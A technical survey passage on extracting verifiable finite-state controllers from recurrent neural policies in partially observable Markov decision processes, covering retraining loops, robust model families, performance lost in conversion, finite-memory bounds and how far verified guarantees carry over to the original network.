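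The 2020 paper by Carr and colleagues is inconsistent about when to add memory and when to retrain. In its outline, the method adds memory when entropy is high and retrains when it is low, but the introduction and detailed description reverse this. In the 2021 article, the method always retrains at high entropy. The five-state example fits this version, since the controller that always goes up has entropy 0 and adding a second memory node fixes it.

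The 2020 outline justifies the opposite rule with the concern that extra nodes may only record the network's extrapolations. The 2021 experiments partly confirm this. Controllers with more nodes tended to act more arbitrarily than controllers with fewer when the network had trained on few samples, and less arbitrarily when it had trained on many. Extra nodes therefore seem to help only once the network has enough data, which is a good reason to retrain first.

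The test can still give the wrong diagnosis, because too little memory can also cause high entropy. In the five-state example, the right first move is up from two of the three starting states and down from the third. A network trained on one sample run from each starting state goes up with probability 2/3, which has an entropy of 0.92. A one-node controller that copies this choice succeeds with probability 0.78 and fails the check, and the test indicates that more data is needed. But the split correctly reflects the agent's uncertainty about where it started, and a larger sample of the same kind would not change it. Low entropy is also weak evidence of good training. A network can assign high probability to the wrong action, in which case the loop adds nodes that copy a bad policy more precisely.

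### New training data

The first training runs come from a policy for the fully observable model, and the network trains only on their observations and actions. For retraining, the researchers start the simulated runs in critical states, so that the training data include more of the situations where the controller failed.

They also change the policy that generates the runs. For each observation $z$, a linear program chooses a single distribution over actions for all the states that produce $z$:

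$$\max_{\pi(\cdot \mid z)} \; \min_{s:\, O(s) = z} \; \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid z) \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a)\, p^*(s').$$

Here $p^*(s')$ is the probability of success from the next state $s'$ before the change. The program uses a one-step lookahead to maximize the lowest probability of success among these states.

Suppose two states look the same to the agent. In the first, going left succeeds with probability 0.9 and going right with probability 0.3. In the second, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8. A policy that sees the state goes left in the first and right in the second, but the agent cannot copy that. If it always went left, it would succeed with probability only 0.2 in the second state. The program instead goes left with probability 5/12, which gives a success probability of 0.55 in both states. The training runs are then closer to what the agent could actually do.

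This improvement is only local, because $p^*$ describes how well the agent did before the change. In the five-state example, the one-node controller that goes up with probability 2/3 has success probabilities 2/3, 1 and 2/3 from $s_0$, $s_1$ and $s_2$. With these values, the program's solution is to always go up, with a predicted success probability of 1 from all three states. In fact, always going up succeeds with probability 1/3, less than half the old value. State $s_1$ had the value 1 only because the agent would eventually go down, which it no longer does.

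Carr and colleagues, who used the same kind of program in a 2019 paper, warn that the program guarantees nothing about the overall behaviour. A bad step can waste an iteration, but it doesn't make the final result wrong, because the researchers use the new distribution only to generate data, and they check every later controller from scratch.

### Ten rounds of improvement

Carr and colleagues ran the loop ten times on every problem, even if an early controller was already good enough, to get the probability or reward as high as possible. They tracked the number of critical states in Navigation and Slippery, both on five-by-five grids, and in RockSample, where a Mars rover looks for rocks worth drilling. In all three, this number fell as the probability of success or the reward rose, and the policy generally improved little after the eighth round. They reported success probabilities of 0.95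 for Navigation and 0.89 for Slippery, and a reward of 16.1 for RockSample.

Some critical states can remain even when the agent is nearly certain to succeed from the initial state, because it may hardly ever reach them. An engineer who expects the real environment to differ from the model may still want to fix them.

For requirements about the order of events, the researchers also tried collecting critical triples of memory node, environment state and automaton state. In Slippery, a triple shows whether the agent failed on its way to $G_1$ or to $G_2$. Using triples raised the success probability from 0.80 to 0.85 on a four-by-four grid and from 0.89 to 0.91 on a five-by-five grid. It made no real difference in Navigation, where the requirement is already a simple reachability problem.

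If researchers ran the loop many times and kept the controller with the best simulation score, that score would be too high on average, because the winner is often a controller that was lucky in its test runs. A sound model checker avoids this bias because the bounds it computes hold for each controller, however many others the researchers tried.

### Actions that only gather information

Training on a fully observable policy is fast, but it has a serious weakness. Carr and colleagues use a heuristic called QMDP, which computes the value $Q(s,a)$ of every action in the fully observable model and averages it over the agent's belief $b$:

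$$Q_a(b) = \sum_{s} b(s)\, Q(s,a).$$

The heuristic accounts for the agent's current uncertainty but assumes that the uncertainty will disappear after the next step. Under that assumption, it is never worth taking an action just to learn more.

In RockSample, a rover can check a rock from a distance and get a noisy signal about whether it is worth drilling. The training data came from a policy that already sees the quality of every rock and so has no reason to check any. The data therefore contained no checks, and the network could not learn to make them. As a workaround, Carr and colleagues made the agent check the nearest rock from time to time, a method they call far from optimal.

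| Problem | Reward with an extracted controller | Reward with handwritten memory | Reward with a conventional POMDP solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| RockSample[4, 4] | 16.11 | 17.71 | 18.04 |
| RockSample[5, 5] | 15.00 | 18.40 | 19.23 |
| RockSample[7, 8] | 19.53 | 20.32 | 21.46 |

The extracted controllers did worst on all three problems. On the largest problem, the loop took 36 minutes and the solver took more than five and a half hours, so the loop was still useful when time was short.

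Galesloot and colleagues found a similar weakness in their work on POMDPs with probability intervals. Their networks, which also learned from QMDP, did worst on Intercept, a pursuit game that depends on gathering information. The researchers suggest QMDP as a possible cause. They also tried a heuristic that takes the next observation into account, but saw no major difference.

Reinforcement learning doesn't have this problem, because an agent that tries checking can discover that it leads to more reward later. The critical states would still be useful, and Carr and colleagues suggest starting some training episodes in them so that the agent practises the situations it handles worst. Lexpop doesn't use critical states, but its version for uncertain environments looks for critical models.

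### A family of possible environments

An engineer often does not know which model is right. For example, a warehouse robot may have to work in any of several thousand layouts. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2025) introduced the hidden-model POMDP for this situation. It is a finite set of POMDPs with the same states, actions and observations but different transition probabilities or rewards. One of them is the real environment throughout the run, but the agent is not told which one. Other researchers call such sets multi-environment models.

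A controller's robust value is its value in the worst model of the family:

$$\mathcal{J}^{\pi} = \min_{i} J_i^{\pi},$$

where $J_i^{\pi}$ is the value of controller $\pi$ in model $i$.

In Galesloot and colleagues' example, an agent crosses a small grid with an obstacle in one of three places. The agent can tell only whether the obstacle is in its current row, and wind sometimes blows it south. Each of three controllers, optimized for one obstacle position, hits the obstacle at least once on average in some other position. A two-node controller optimized for all three positions uses its memory to work out where the obstacle is, and its expected penalty corresponds to a 2% chance of hitting the obstacle once.

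Optimizing for the worst case can favor a different controller than optimizing for the average. Suppose a controller goes left with probability $q$, and left is correct in one model and wrong in the other. The probability of success is $q$ in one model and $1-q$ in the other. The average is 1/2 for every $q$, so maximizing it does not favor any controller. The worst case is best at $q = 1/2$, while a controller that always goes the same way always fails in one of the models. This is one reason robust controllers often need random actions.

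### Finding the worst model

Computing the robust value by checking the controller in every model separately is slow for large families, and the largest one that Galesloot and colleagues test has 131,000 members. They instead use PAYNT, a program built on Storm that can analyse many models at once. Most models in a family are largely the same, so the method merges the transitions they share. Where the models differ, the merged model has a choice between the variants. Composing the merged model with the controller gives an MDP, and the model checker can compute the lowest value over all choices.

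For example, suppose a robot reads a sensor twice and starts a pump only if the two readings agree. A reading is "high" with probability 0.4 in one model and 0.6 in the other. The robot stores the first reading in its memory node. In the merged model, the lowest probability of starting the pump is 0.4, reached by using the first model's probabilities after a high reading and the second model's after a low one. No member of the family combines the two models in this way. PAYNT then splits the family and analyses the parts. In each of the two models, the true probability is $0.4^2 + 0.6^2 = 0.52$.

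In a larger family, PAYNT often doesn't need to split. If the choices all come from one model, that model is the worst case. If the bound for a group of models is better than the worst model found so far, PAYNT can discard the group. In either case the result is exact up to numerical error, and it comes with a specific model in which the controller performs that badly. This model serves the same purpose as the critical states in the loop of Carr and colleagues.

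### Training against the worst case

The 2025 paper's own algorithm, RFPG (robust finite-memory policy gradient), directly adjusts the action and memory probabilities of a finite-state controller, without using a neural network. It finds the worst model with PAYNT, computes exactly how a small change in each probability would affect the controller's value on that model, takes ten steps in the direction of improvement, and then looks for the worst model again.

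An update can lower the controller's worst-case value. In the example with left and right, a controller with $q = 0.4$ does worst in the model that rewards going left, so the algorithm raises $q$. If it overshoots to 0.7, the other model becomes the worst case, and the worst-case value falls from 0.4 to 0.3. RFPG therefore keeps the best controller it has found so far.

Lexpop uses the same kind of loop with a recurrent network. Hudák and colleagues begin with a few random models, usually six. They train the network on these models by reinforcement learning, extract a controller with one of the methods described earlier, and use PAYNT to find the model on which the controller performs worst. They then add that model to the training set and continue training the same network.

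The newest model gets most of the training. Lexpop runs 256 simulations in parallel, and each model gets 40% as many as the next newer one. With three models, the newest gets about 164 simulations, the next 66 and the oldest 26. With seven or more, the seventh newest gets less than one on average. The network can therefore get worse on old models, although PAYNT will find such a model again if it becomes the worst case. PAYNT checks the whole family every time, so the guarantee also covers models that the network never trained on.

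The comparison between Lexpop and RFPG covers seven families, with ten runs of one hour each. The table gives the average of the middle half of the runs, and higher values are better:

| Family | States per model | Models | RFPG | Lexpop with Alergia | Lexpop with SIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rover | 86 | 6,000 | 299.24 | 290.17 | 294.68 |
| obstacles-8-5 | 380 | 12,000 | −205.05 | −225.98 | −218.29 |
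| network | 4,000 | 140 | 3.51 | 3.76 | 3.78 |
| avoid | 13,000 | 1,600 | −174.23 | −161.01 | −163.15 |
| drone-2-6-1 | 44,000 | 3,200 | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| avoid-large | 45,000 | 7,056 | −228.42 | −172.80 | −170.53 |
| moving_obstacles | 262,000 | 400 | −2113.79 | −158.98 | −86.86 |

RFPG was better on the two families with the smallest models, where it can compute exact gradients. Lexpop was better on the rest, and by a very large margin on drone-2-6-1 and moving_obstacles. On those two, Hudák and colleagues had to reduce RFPG to one memory node because otherwise it could not finish even its first iteration. The results show that RFPG doesn't scale to models of this size, but not how good its controllers would be with the same memory and enough time.

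The avoid families give a fairer comparison, since RFPG could use up to four nodes there. On avoid-large, Lexpop was clearly better on average, and its best run reached −141.63, against −166.14 for RFPG. On the smaller avoid family, the best runs were almost equal, at −140.88 for Lexpop with SIG and −139.84 for RFPG. Hudák and colleagues left out the family with 131,000 models, so their results provide little evidence about families that large.

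### Random models and worst models

A simpler way to train an agent for many environment models is to pick the models at random, which roboticists call domain randomization. This works if the agent would learn much the same thing from most models, but it works badly if only a few are dangerous, because training will rarely include them. With 3,200 models, twenty random draws have a 0.6% chance of including any particular one.

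Experiments with both algorithms fit this explanation. Galesloot and colleagues compared RFPG with a version that picks a random model in each iteration. The random version did almost as well on a family of 140 models, but on the family of 131,000, its values were much worse and fluctuated strongly during training. Hudák and colleagues made the same comparison with Lexpop on drone-2-6-1. With random models, training was unstable, and the extracted controller's robust value was far below the network's average on its training models. Choosing the worst models stabilized training somewhat and narrowed this gap.

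Testing a controller only on the few models it was trained on can also make it look safer than it is. Galesloot and colleagues ran RFPG on a sample of ten models from the obstacles family. In one such run, the controller's worst value was −149 on those ten models and −220 on all 12,000. Training on the full family gave −206.

### Families with infinitely many members

A finite family covers only the models that the engineer lists. Often the engineer is unsure of a number, such as the probability that a wheel slips, so there are infinitely many possible models. A robust POMDP describes such a family by using intervals for the probabilities.

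In the sensor example, if the engineer lists only the models with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6, the worst probability of starting the pump is 0.52. But if the true probability is 0.5, the pump starts with probability 0.50. The guarantee of 0.52 is therefore correct for the two listed models but slightly too optimistic for a model between them. Adding more values makes such gaps smaller, but ten uncertain probabilities with three values each already give 59,049 models, and the values in between still have no guarantee.

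The interval method of Galesloot and colleagues covers every value from 0.4 to 0.6, but it chooses the worst value separately for each memory node, as if an opponent picked a new one at every step. In the sensor example, the opponent picks 0.4 after a high reading and 0.6 after a low one, which gives a guaranteed probability of only 0.40.

| What the model checker covers | Guaranteed probability of starting the pump |
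|---|---|
| Two listed models, 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.52 |
| Any fixed probability from 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.50 |
| A probability that can change at every step | 0.40 |

The bound 0.40 is sound for every fixed probability in the range, but no fixed probability attains it. Galesloot and colleagues prove that this bound is conservative compared with one where the opponent must make the same choice at every memory node. PAYNT can remove this conservatism for a finite family of models by splitting the family until each part contains a single model. Splitting doesn't work for an interval, because every part still contains infinitely many models.

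The pessimistic value may be the right one if the environment really changes during a run, such as when a road gets wetter. But if the probability is fixed and unknown, the bound can lead us to reject a controller that is good enough. Intervals also describe only some kinds of uncertainty. A finite family can express that a door may or may not exist, but the intervals used by Galesloot and colleagues cannot, because every possible transition must have a positive lower bound.

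The opponent's strategy also makes a poor training environment, because no single POMDP in the family behaves like it. To retrain their network, Galesloot and colleagues use another linear program to look for one fixed set of probabilities that is as bad as possible for the current controller. This method is a heuristic because the program adds up the costs over all memory nodes without weighting them by how often the controller is in each, so the resulting model may not be the true worst case. The guarantee doesn't depend on this model, since they compute the controller's value separately against the full opponent.

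They tested the method on four problems and measured expected cost. In Aircraft, an aircraft has to avoid colliding with an intruder, and the probabilities for the pilot's responsiveness and the intruder's changes of direction can each lie anywhere between 0.6 and 0.8. The method's median guaranteed cost was 103.3, compared with 116.0 for an earlier method by Cubuktepe and colleagues that directly optimizes a controller of fixed size. No policy can guarantee less than 94.2, the optimum for an agent that sees the full state. On Intercept, the earlier method did better with a three-node controller.

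Worst-case training also beat training on random or fixed models on Aircraft and Intercept. But on Evade, ignoring the uncertainty sometimes worked as well, and on Avoid, training on the upper end of every interval did slightly better, probably because those values were close to the worst case. An engineer cannot rely on such luck, and training on the lower ends of the same intervals gave very poor results.

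## How much performance the conversion costs

An extracted controller may perform worse than the network it replaces. In the most recent experiments with single models, the loss was usually between 1% and 5%. In an older experiment on the Atari game Breakout, the extracted controller lost nearly half of the network's score.

Performance can drop because of rounding, too few nodes, transitions that minimization introduces, or rare situations that the extraction copies badly. The respective remedies are fine-tuning, more nodes, a complete table and more varied recordings. It therefore helps to know the cause of a loss, but few experiments isolate a single one.

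### Rounding errors in Atari policies

Koul and colleagues measured the effect of rounding on six Atari games. They scored each network as trained, after inserting the bottlenecks, and again after fine-tuning. The ranges below cover four combinations of bottleneck sizes:

| Game | Network | Bottlenecks inserted | After fine-tuning | Nodes after minimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 20 | 21 | 3 to 4 |
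| Freeway | 21 | 21 | not needed | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | not needed | 24 to 33 |
| Boxing | 100 | 94 to 98 | 97 to 100 | 13 to 14 |
| Breakout | 773 | 25 to 85 | 377 to 423 | 8 to 11 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 365 to 520 | 1,040 to 1,430 | 6 to 12 |

Rounding alone cut the Breakout score by about 90% or more and the Space Invaders score by over 70%. Fine-tuning recovered much of the loss, but the best machines reached 55% of the network's score on Breakout and 79% on Space Invaders.

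The loss probably comes from errors that build up over time, because a slightly wrong memory changes the action, which changes the next screen. A shortage of codes doesn't explain it. In Breakout, both configurations with 64 memory units scored higher than both with 128, and none of the machines used more than 1,900 codes.

Rounding may not have to reduce performance this much. Danesh and colleagues later extracted machines from slightly different networks, with bottlenecks no larger than those of Koul and colleagues. Their Space Invaders machines scored 1,820, the same as Koul and colleagues' network. They don't report their own network's score on that game, so this is only weak evidence.

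### A missed button press

Koul and colleagues traced the remaining performance losses in Breakout and Space Invaders to poor reconstruction in rare parts of the games. In Breakout, the player has to press the fire button to continue after clearing the first board. The extracted machine doesn't press it, so the game times out.

Training a bottleneck reduces its average error over all recorded steps, so rare situations have little effect on what it learns. A situation that makes up one step in a thousand contributes only about 9% of the total error, even if its error is a hundred times the usual. The random actions that Koul and colleagues mixed into their recordings may have made this worse, because a player that sometimes moves at random will seldom clear a board.

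Koul and colleagues suggest looking for training methods that capture critical information in such states. One option is to give these states more weight, but that requires knowing which states they are. An engineer with a model of the environment can use the model checker to list them, as the critical pairs described in the previous section. Koul and colleagues had no such model for Atari.

### Losses from minimization

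Danesh and colleagues scored their machines before and after minimization, which isolates the effect of the filled gaps. Higher scores are better in every row:

| Task | States before | States after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, larger bottleneck | 1,389 | 19 | 204.9 | 147 |
| LunarLander, smaller bottleneck | 1,426 | 41 | 180.4 | 165 |
| Acrobot, larger bottlenecks | 42 | 3 | −77.1 | −86 |
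| Acrobot, smaller bottlenecks | 12 | 3 | −77.1 | −80 |
| CartPole, both sizes | 7 to 8 | 3 | 500 | 500 |
| Seven Atari games | 383 to 2,479 | 3 to 30 | various | unchanged |

The LunarLander machine that started with the higher score lost 28% of it and ended up worse than the other, which lost 9%. The minimizer also shrank the first machine more. Two machines are too few to establish a pattern, but one would expect this result if every merge risks introducing a wrong transition.

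The unchanged Atari scores are weak evidence that minimization is harmless. These games were deterministic, so a machine that always picks the same action in the same node plays the same game every time. The recording contains every transition used in that game, and the minimizer preserves recorded transitions, so the score cannot change however badly the minimizer fills in the missing ones. The three control tasks have random elements, so a new run can reach a combination of node and observation that is not in the recording.

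### Policies that can ignore the screen

Danesh and colleagues also tested whether the Atari policies needed their observations at all. At each decision point, a node where the next node depends on the observation, they removed branches one at a time, starting with the least used. Whenever the machine would have taken a removed branch, they redirected it to the most common one. They restored the branch if the score fell by more than a set tolerance.

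Pruning removed every decision point from all fourteen Atari machines, two for each of seven games. The pruned machines played a fixed sequence of actions without using the screen input, and none scored lower than before, including a Space Invaders machine that had 102 decision points. In Pong, a machine chose between several loops according to the exact position of the ball, which differs slightly between even and odd rounds, but one loop was enough to win every point. Pruning gave the same result with R2D2, a stronger learning algorithm whose Space Invaders policies scored over 50,000.

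In LunarLander, by contrast, pruning removed only 11 of 195 decision points from one machine and 19 of 249 from the other, but the scores still fell by about 4%.

In a deterministic game, a fixed list of actions can reproduce any score a policy achieves. Such a list is a finite-state controller with one node per step, so a lossless conversion always exists. The Atari scores therefore show how well the extraction procedure works, but they show very little about how much memory a policy needs when it has to react to chance events.

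Danesh and colleagues also tried stochastic versions of the Atari games. Most of the codes appeared in only one episode. The quantization may have been inadequate, or the network may have memorized many separate courses of play and matched each new situation to the nearest one. In either case, a new episode would mostly visit nodes missing from the table, and the controller's behaviour there would depend on how someone filled in the missing entries.

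### Networks and controllers in Lexpop

The Lexpop experiments are a better test because the environments are random and the model checker computes each controller's exact value, up to numerical error. Hudák and colleagues trained ten networks for each of seven models and extracted controllers from them with both of their methods. The table shows the average of the middle half of the runs, together with the result of SAYNT, a solver that combines exploring beliefs with searching for finite-state controllers. Higher values are better:

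| Model | States | Network | Alergia | SIG, three nodes | SAYNT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze-10 | 4,800 | 8.86 | 8.52 | 8.54 | 8.59 |
| rocks-16 | 11,000 | −48.17 | −51.49 | −48.70 | −36.91 |
| network-3-8-20 | 17,000 | −7.36 | −8.07 | −7.70 | −10.45 |
| network-5-10-8 | 117,000 | −12.56 | −13.76 | −12.71 | −16.12 |
| intercept-16 | 130,000 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| evade-n17 | 314,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
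| drone-2-8-1 | 520,000 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.40 |

The three-node controllers performed between 1% and 5% worse than the networks. Alergia's controllers performed up to 10% worse, even though they had more nodes on every model, so how well the extraction uses the nodes can matter more than how many there are. On network-5-10-8, for example, Alergia's controllers had 11 nodes on average and still did clearly worse than SIG's three-node controllers.

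A small drop in average performance can still mean a large increase in failures. On intercept-16, the network's success probability rounds to 1.00, so it fails in less than 0.5% of runs, while the three-node controller fails in about 1%. The controller's success probability is only 1% lower, but its failure rate may be two or more times as high.

### Simulated and computed values

The network column contains estimates from simulation. Hudák and colleagues ran 512 simulations in parallel, mostly cut off at about 600 steps, and counted unfinished runs as failures. The cut-off, which does not apply to the controller values, can make a slow network look worse than it is. If a network reaches its goal with probability 0.005 at each step, it eventually succeeds with probability 1, but only 95% of its runs succeed within 600 steps. A computed value of 0.96 for its controller would then look like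 an improvement. On models that measure costs, the cut-off could also make a network look better than it is, because a run that stops early avoids its remaining costs.

The bias is probably small here. Hudák and colleagues also simulated the extracted controllers and got results close to the computed values.

Random variation matters for the smallest differences. Most estimates come from more than two thousand episodes, so the standard error for one network is about 0.008 at a success probability of 0.85. The difference of 0.01 on evade-n17 is barely larger, though averaging over several networks makes it somewhat more reliable. The comparison also includes the effect of handling forbidden actions differently, because they were removed before extraction, while the simulator replaced them with random permitted ones.

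### When a solver does better

SAYNT had 30 minutes per model, about as long as training and extraction took together. The extracted controllers clearly outperformed SAYNT on the five largest models. According to Hudák and colleagues, SAYNT had too many beliefs to explore on the large models, so it relied mainly on an initial memoryless policy and didn't improve on it.

On rocks-16, SAYNT beat Lexpop's controller by 11.8 points. The network was already 11.3 points behind and the conversion added only 0.5, so a perfect extraction method would hardly have helped. The loss relative to the network can therefore be a poor guide to a controller's quality. On maze-10, the network's estimated value was higher than SAYNT's, but the controllers' values were slightly lower than SAYNT's. The conversion therefore eliminated Lexpop's lead, although the remaining difference from SAYNT isn't statistically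 significant.

### When more memory would help

On avoid-large, one of the model families from the previous section, the difference in performance between the network and its controllers grew as the network improved, probably because the network learned to use more of its memory, which it needs to work out both where it is and which model it is in.

Part of the plotted gap comes from comparing different measures, because the plot shows the network's average value over the models it trained on but the controller's worst value over the whole family. Even a perfect copy of the network would usually do worse on the second measure. Hudák and colleagues therefore also simulated the controllers on the training models. They then removed the discrete layers from the surrogate network, so it passed its continuous hidden state directly to the next step. This version matched the original network on the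 same models, and they conclude that the limited memory causes the gap.

The experiment rules out a general failure to imitate the network. It doesn't quite prove that the limit of ten nodes is too low, because removing the discrete layers also makes the surrogate easier to train. Repeating the extraction with 20 or 50 nodes would distinguish between the two explanations.

Carr and colleagues varied the number of nodes in the controller. On most of their benchmarks, performance stopped improving noticeably between six and eight nodes, and on a four-by-four Navigation grid two were enough. Some problems need at least a little memory. In the largest RockSample problem, a rover without memory cannot remember whether a rock it has checked is worth drilling, so the best one-node controller drives to the exit without drilling. It earns a reward of 10, about half of what the extracted controller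 with memory earned.

On the ten-by-ten Navigation grid, using two memory nodes with handwritten updates raised the success probability from 0.79 to 0.83, but increased the total time from 823 seconds to 1,185. Using eight nodes took 1,489 seconds and did not raise the probability further. The extracted controller's better update rule raised it to 0.85.

Performance may have levelled off because the controller already performed as well as the network, or because the extraction made poor use of the extra nodes. Carr and colleagues don't report the networks' own success probabilities, so the plateau doesn't show which explanation is right.

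### The claim of results within 2% of optimal

In 2020, Carr and colleagues stated that their controllers came within 2% of the optimum. Their results table allows a check on the seven problems that at least one conventional solver could handle:

| Problem | Extracted controller | Best solver value | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze(1), cost | 4.33 | 4.30 | 0.7% |
| Maze(2), cost | 5.34 | 5.23 | 2.1% |
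| Maze(5), cost | 13.29 | 12.04 | 10.4% |
| Grid(3), cost | 2.90 | 2.88 | 0.7% |
| Grid(4), cost | 4.20 | 4.13 | 1.7% |
| Grid(5), cost | 5.91 | 5.42 | 9.0% |
| Navigation(4), success probability | 0.92 | 0.93 | 1.1% |

The claim holds for four problems and nearly holds for Maze(2), but it is far from true for Maze(5) and Grid(5). For Maze(5), the figure may come from a comparison with PRISM-POMDP, which gave only a bound of 13.00. The controller is 2.2% worse than that bound, but the other solver found a policy with a cost of 12.04.

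The 2021 article repeats the claim, although the results on its additional problems support it even less. The extracted controllers fell short of the solver by 9% to 22% on the three RockSample problems, and by 11% and 4% on the two smaller Slippery grids. The two papers also report different success probabilities for the ten-by-ten Navigation grid, 0.90 and 0.85, but the same running time.

These shortfalls result from both weaknesses in the training and performance lost in the conversion. In Maze and Grid, they grew with the size of the problem. Neither solver finished on the largest problems, where extraction is most useful, so the distance from the optimum is unknown there.

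### A bound on the loss from finite memory

None of these experiments shows how much performance even the best controller of a given size must lose. *Near Optimality of Finite Memory Feedback Policies* (Kara and Yüksel, 2020) proves a bound on this loss for finite-window policies, which act on only the last $N$ observations and actions. Such a policy is a finite-state controller with one memory node for each possible content of the window, so the number of nodes grows quickly with $N$. With two possible observations and two possible actions, a window holding the current observation and the previous five observations and actions requires $2^6 \times 2^5 = 2{,}048$ nodes.

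The proof compares the beliefs of two agents. The first updates its belief on the entire history. The second starts from a fixed guess $N$ steps ago and updates on the same observations and actions since then. If the two beliefs are almost the same by now, a property called filter stability, forgetting the older history reduces performance only slightly.

Its speed depends on how much the rows of the model's probability tables overlap. For two rows, take the smaller of the two entries in each column and add these numbers up. The Dobrushin coefficient $\delta$ is the lowest such sum over all pairs of rows. Let $\delta(T)$ be this coefficient for the state transitions under the worst action, and $\delta(Q)$ the one for the observation probabilities. If the guess doesn't exclude any state that is actually possible, the expected distance between the beliefs after $N$ steps is at most

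$$2\alpha^N, \qquad \alpha = (1 - \delta(T))\,(2 - \delta(Q)).$$

For example, suppose a machine has two modes and switches between them with probability 0.3 at each step, whatever the agent does. A sensor reports the correct mode 80% of the time. Then $\delta(T) = 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6$, $\delta(Q) = 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4$ and $\alpha = 0.4 \times 1.6 = 0.64$. The distance can range from 0 to 2, and the bound is 0.21 after five steps and 0.02 after ten.

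Kara and Yüksel then show that the extra expected cost of their finite-window policy is at most a constant times the expected distance between the beliefs, so it shrinks exponentially as the window grows. This requires $\alpha < 1$, finitely many observations and actions, and costs and transition probabilities that vary smoothly with the state. It also requires discounted costs, with a discount factor

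$$\beta < \frac{1}{4\alpha_Z + 1},$$

where $\alpha_Z$ limits how strongly a change in the current belief can affect the next one.

The condition on $\beta$ is very restrictive. Kara and Yüksel's general estimate of $\alpha_Z$ is at least 2.2 in the two-mode example, so the bound applies only if $\beta$ is below about 0.1, which means a cost one step in the future counts for less than a tenth of a cost now. Lexpop, by contrast, trains with a discount factor of 0.995. Kara and Yüksel also prove results under complementary conditions, and the review *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control* (2024) cites later work with refined bounds.

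The bound is also on expected cost, so unlikely histories have little influence on it. Kara and Yüksel suggest leaving out very improbable windows to save computation, which is sensible for average performance but could remove the situations that lead to a rare accident.

A small controller can work well without filter stability. In the corridor example from the section on composition, the agent must remember a signal until it reaches a junction. The states after a "left" signal never lead to those after a "right" signal, so the overlap is 0, $\alpha$ is 2 and the theorem gives no guarantee. If moving on is the only action in the corridor, a window shorter than the corridor holds no information about the signal by the time the agent reaches the junction. A three-node controller still never hits the hazard, because it only needs to store the signal, not how long ago it came.

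Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, describe more generally what a memory has to preserve. They call a summary of the history an information state if the agent can update it step by step and use it to compute the expected reward and predict the next observation. In the corridor, the memory node and the current observation together form an information state.

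For reachability without discounting, finite memory can still come arbitrarily close to the best probability. A policy that reaches the goal with probability $p$ has a probability close to $p$ of reaching it within some finite number of steps, and it needs only finite memory for those steps. But no algorithm can compute a sufficient number of controller nodes for every POMDP. If one could, a program could approximate the best probability by finding the best controller of that size, and Madani, Hanks and Condon proved that this approximation is impossible in general.

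## What the verified result says about the network and the world

A sound model checker proves its result for one controller in one model. In the corridor example, the composed model contains the three-node controller and the eight environment states, but not the recurrent network. Carr and colleagues describe their extracted controller as only a prediction of the network's policy and write that the guarantees "do not directly carry over to the RNN-based policy". When they call the method sound, they mean that each check is correct for the controller's behaviour in the POMDP.

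### A verified hazard of 0 and an actual hazard of 1/64

The corridor controller has a verified hazard probability of 0, but the network's own memory $h$ of a "left" signal fades. It starts at 1 and shrinks by a factor of 0.8 per corridor step. After five steps it is 0.328, and after six it is 0.262, which is below the 0.3 needed to turn left, so the network turns right from the sixth step on.

The agent spends at least six steps in the corridor if it fails to leave after each of the first five, which has probability $(1/2)^5 = 1/32$. After a "right" signal, $h$ is negative and the network turns right however long the corridor takes. Its hazard probability is therefore

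$$\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot \tfrac{1}{32} = \tfrac{1}{64} \approx 0.016.$$

The model checker worked correctly here, but the quantizer's rounding removed the fault that a safety check should find. Simulation can also miss this fault, because a batch of 100 simulated runs of the network contains no accident with probability $(63/64)^{100}$, or about 0.21. The network and the controller disagree only in runs that end in an accident, so a batch without accidents also shows no disagreement between them.

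### How far apart the two probabilities can be

If two policies nearly always choose the same action, their hazard probabilities should be close. Let $\tau$ be a history of observations and actions, and let $\pi(a \mid \tau)$ and $\sigma(a \mid \tau)$ be the probabilities that the network and the controller choose action $a$ after it. The total-variation distance between the two action distributions is

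$$d(\tau) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_a \left| \pi(a \mid \tau) - \sigma(a \mid \tau) \right|.$$

The distance is 0 if the distributions are equal and 1 if they have no action in common. If the network goes left with probability 0.6 and the controller with probability 0.5, and both otherwise go right, the distance is 0.1. For a controller with random memory updates, $\sigma$ is an average over the nodes the controller could be in after $\tau$.

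The hazard probabilities then satisfy

$$\left| P_\pi(\lozenge\, \mathit{hazard}) - P_\sigma(\lozenge\, \mathit{hazard}) \right| \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[ \sum_{t} d(\tau_t) \right],$$

where the sum covers all steps until the run ends and the expectation is over the network's runs.

The proof is a coupling argument, which runs both policies side by side in two copies of the environment with shared random numbers. While the two histories are the same, the two actions can be drawn so that they differ with probability exactly $d(\tau_t)$. If the actions agree, both copies move to the same next state. The runs therefore stay identical until the first disagreement, and one can hit the hazard without the other only after that. The probability that the first disagreement comes at step $t$ is at most the average of $d(\tau_t)$ over the network's runs, and summing over the steps gives the bound.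 *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) proves a closely related inequality by induction over the steps, for the joint distribution of the environment state and the accumulated rewards.

In the corridor, the policies differ only at the junction, after a "left" signal and at least six corridor steps, and $d$ is 1 there. This situation has probability 1/64, so the bound equals the true difference and no smaller bound of this kind is possible.

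Small errors can add up over a long run. Suppose a robot must walk 600 steps along a ledge. The controller never steps off, but the network does so with probability 0.001 at each step. The network then falls in 45% of its runs, even though the two action distributions are 99.9% identical at every step. The bound also gives 45%. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) derives a bound of this form for imitators with memory, in which the number of steps multiplies the error per step.

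A controller that has drifted from the network's usual behaviour may also encounter histories that were not in its training data. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) analyses a remedy called DAgger, which collects histories from the imitator's own runs and labels them with the actions the expert would have taken. A trained network is a convenient expert because it can produce an action for any history with little computation.

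### Harmless and fatal disagreements

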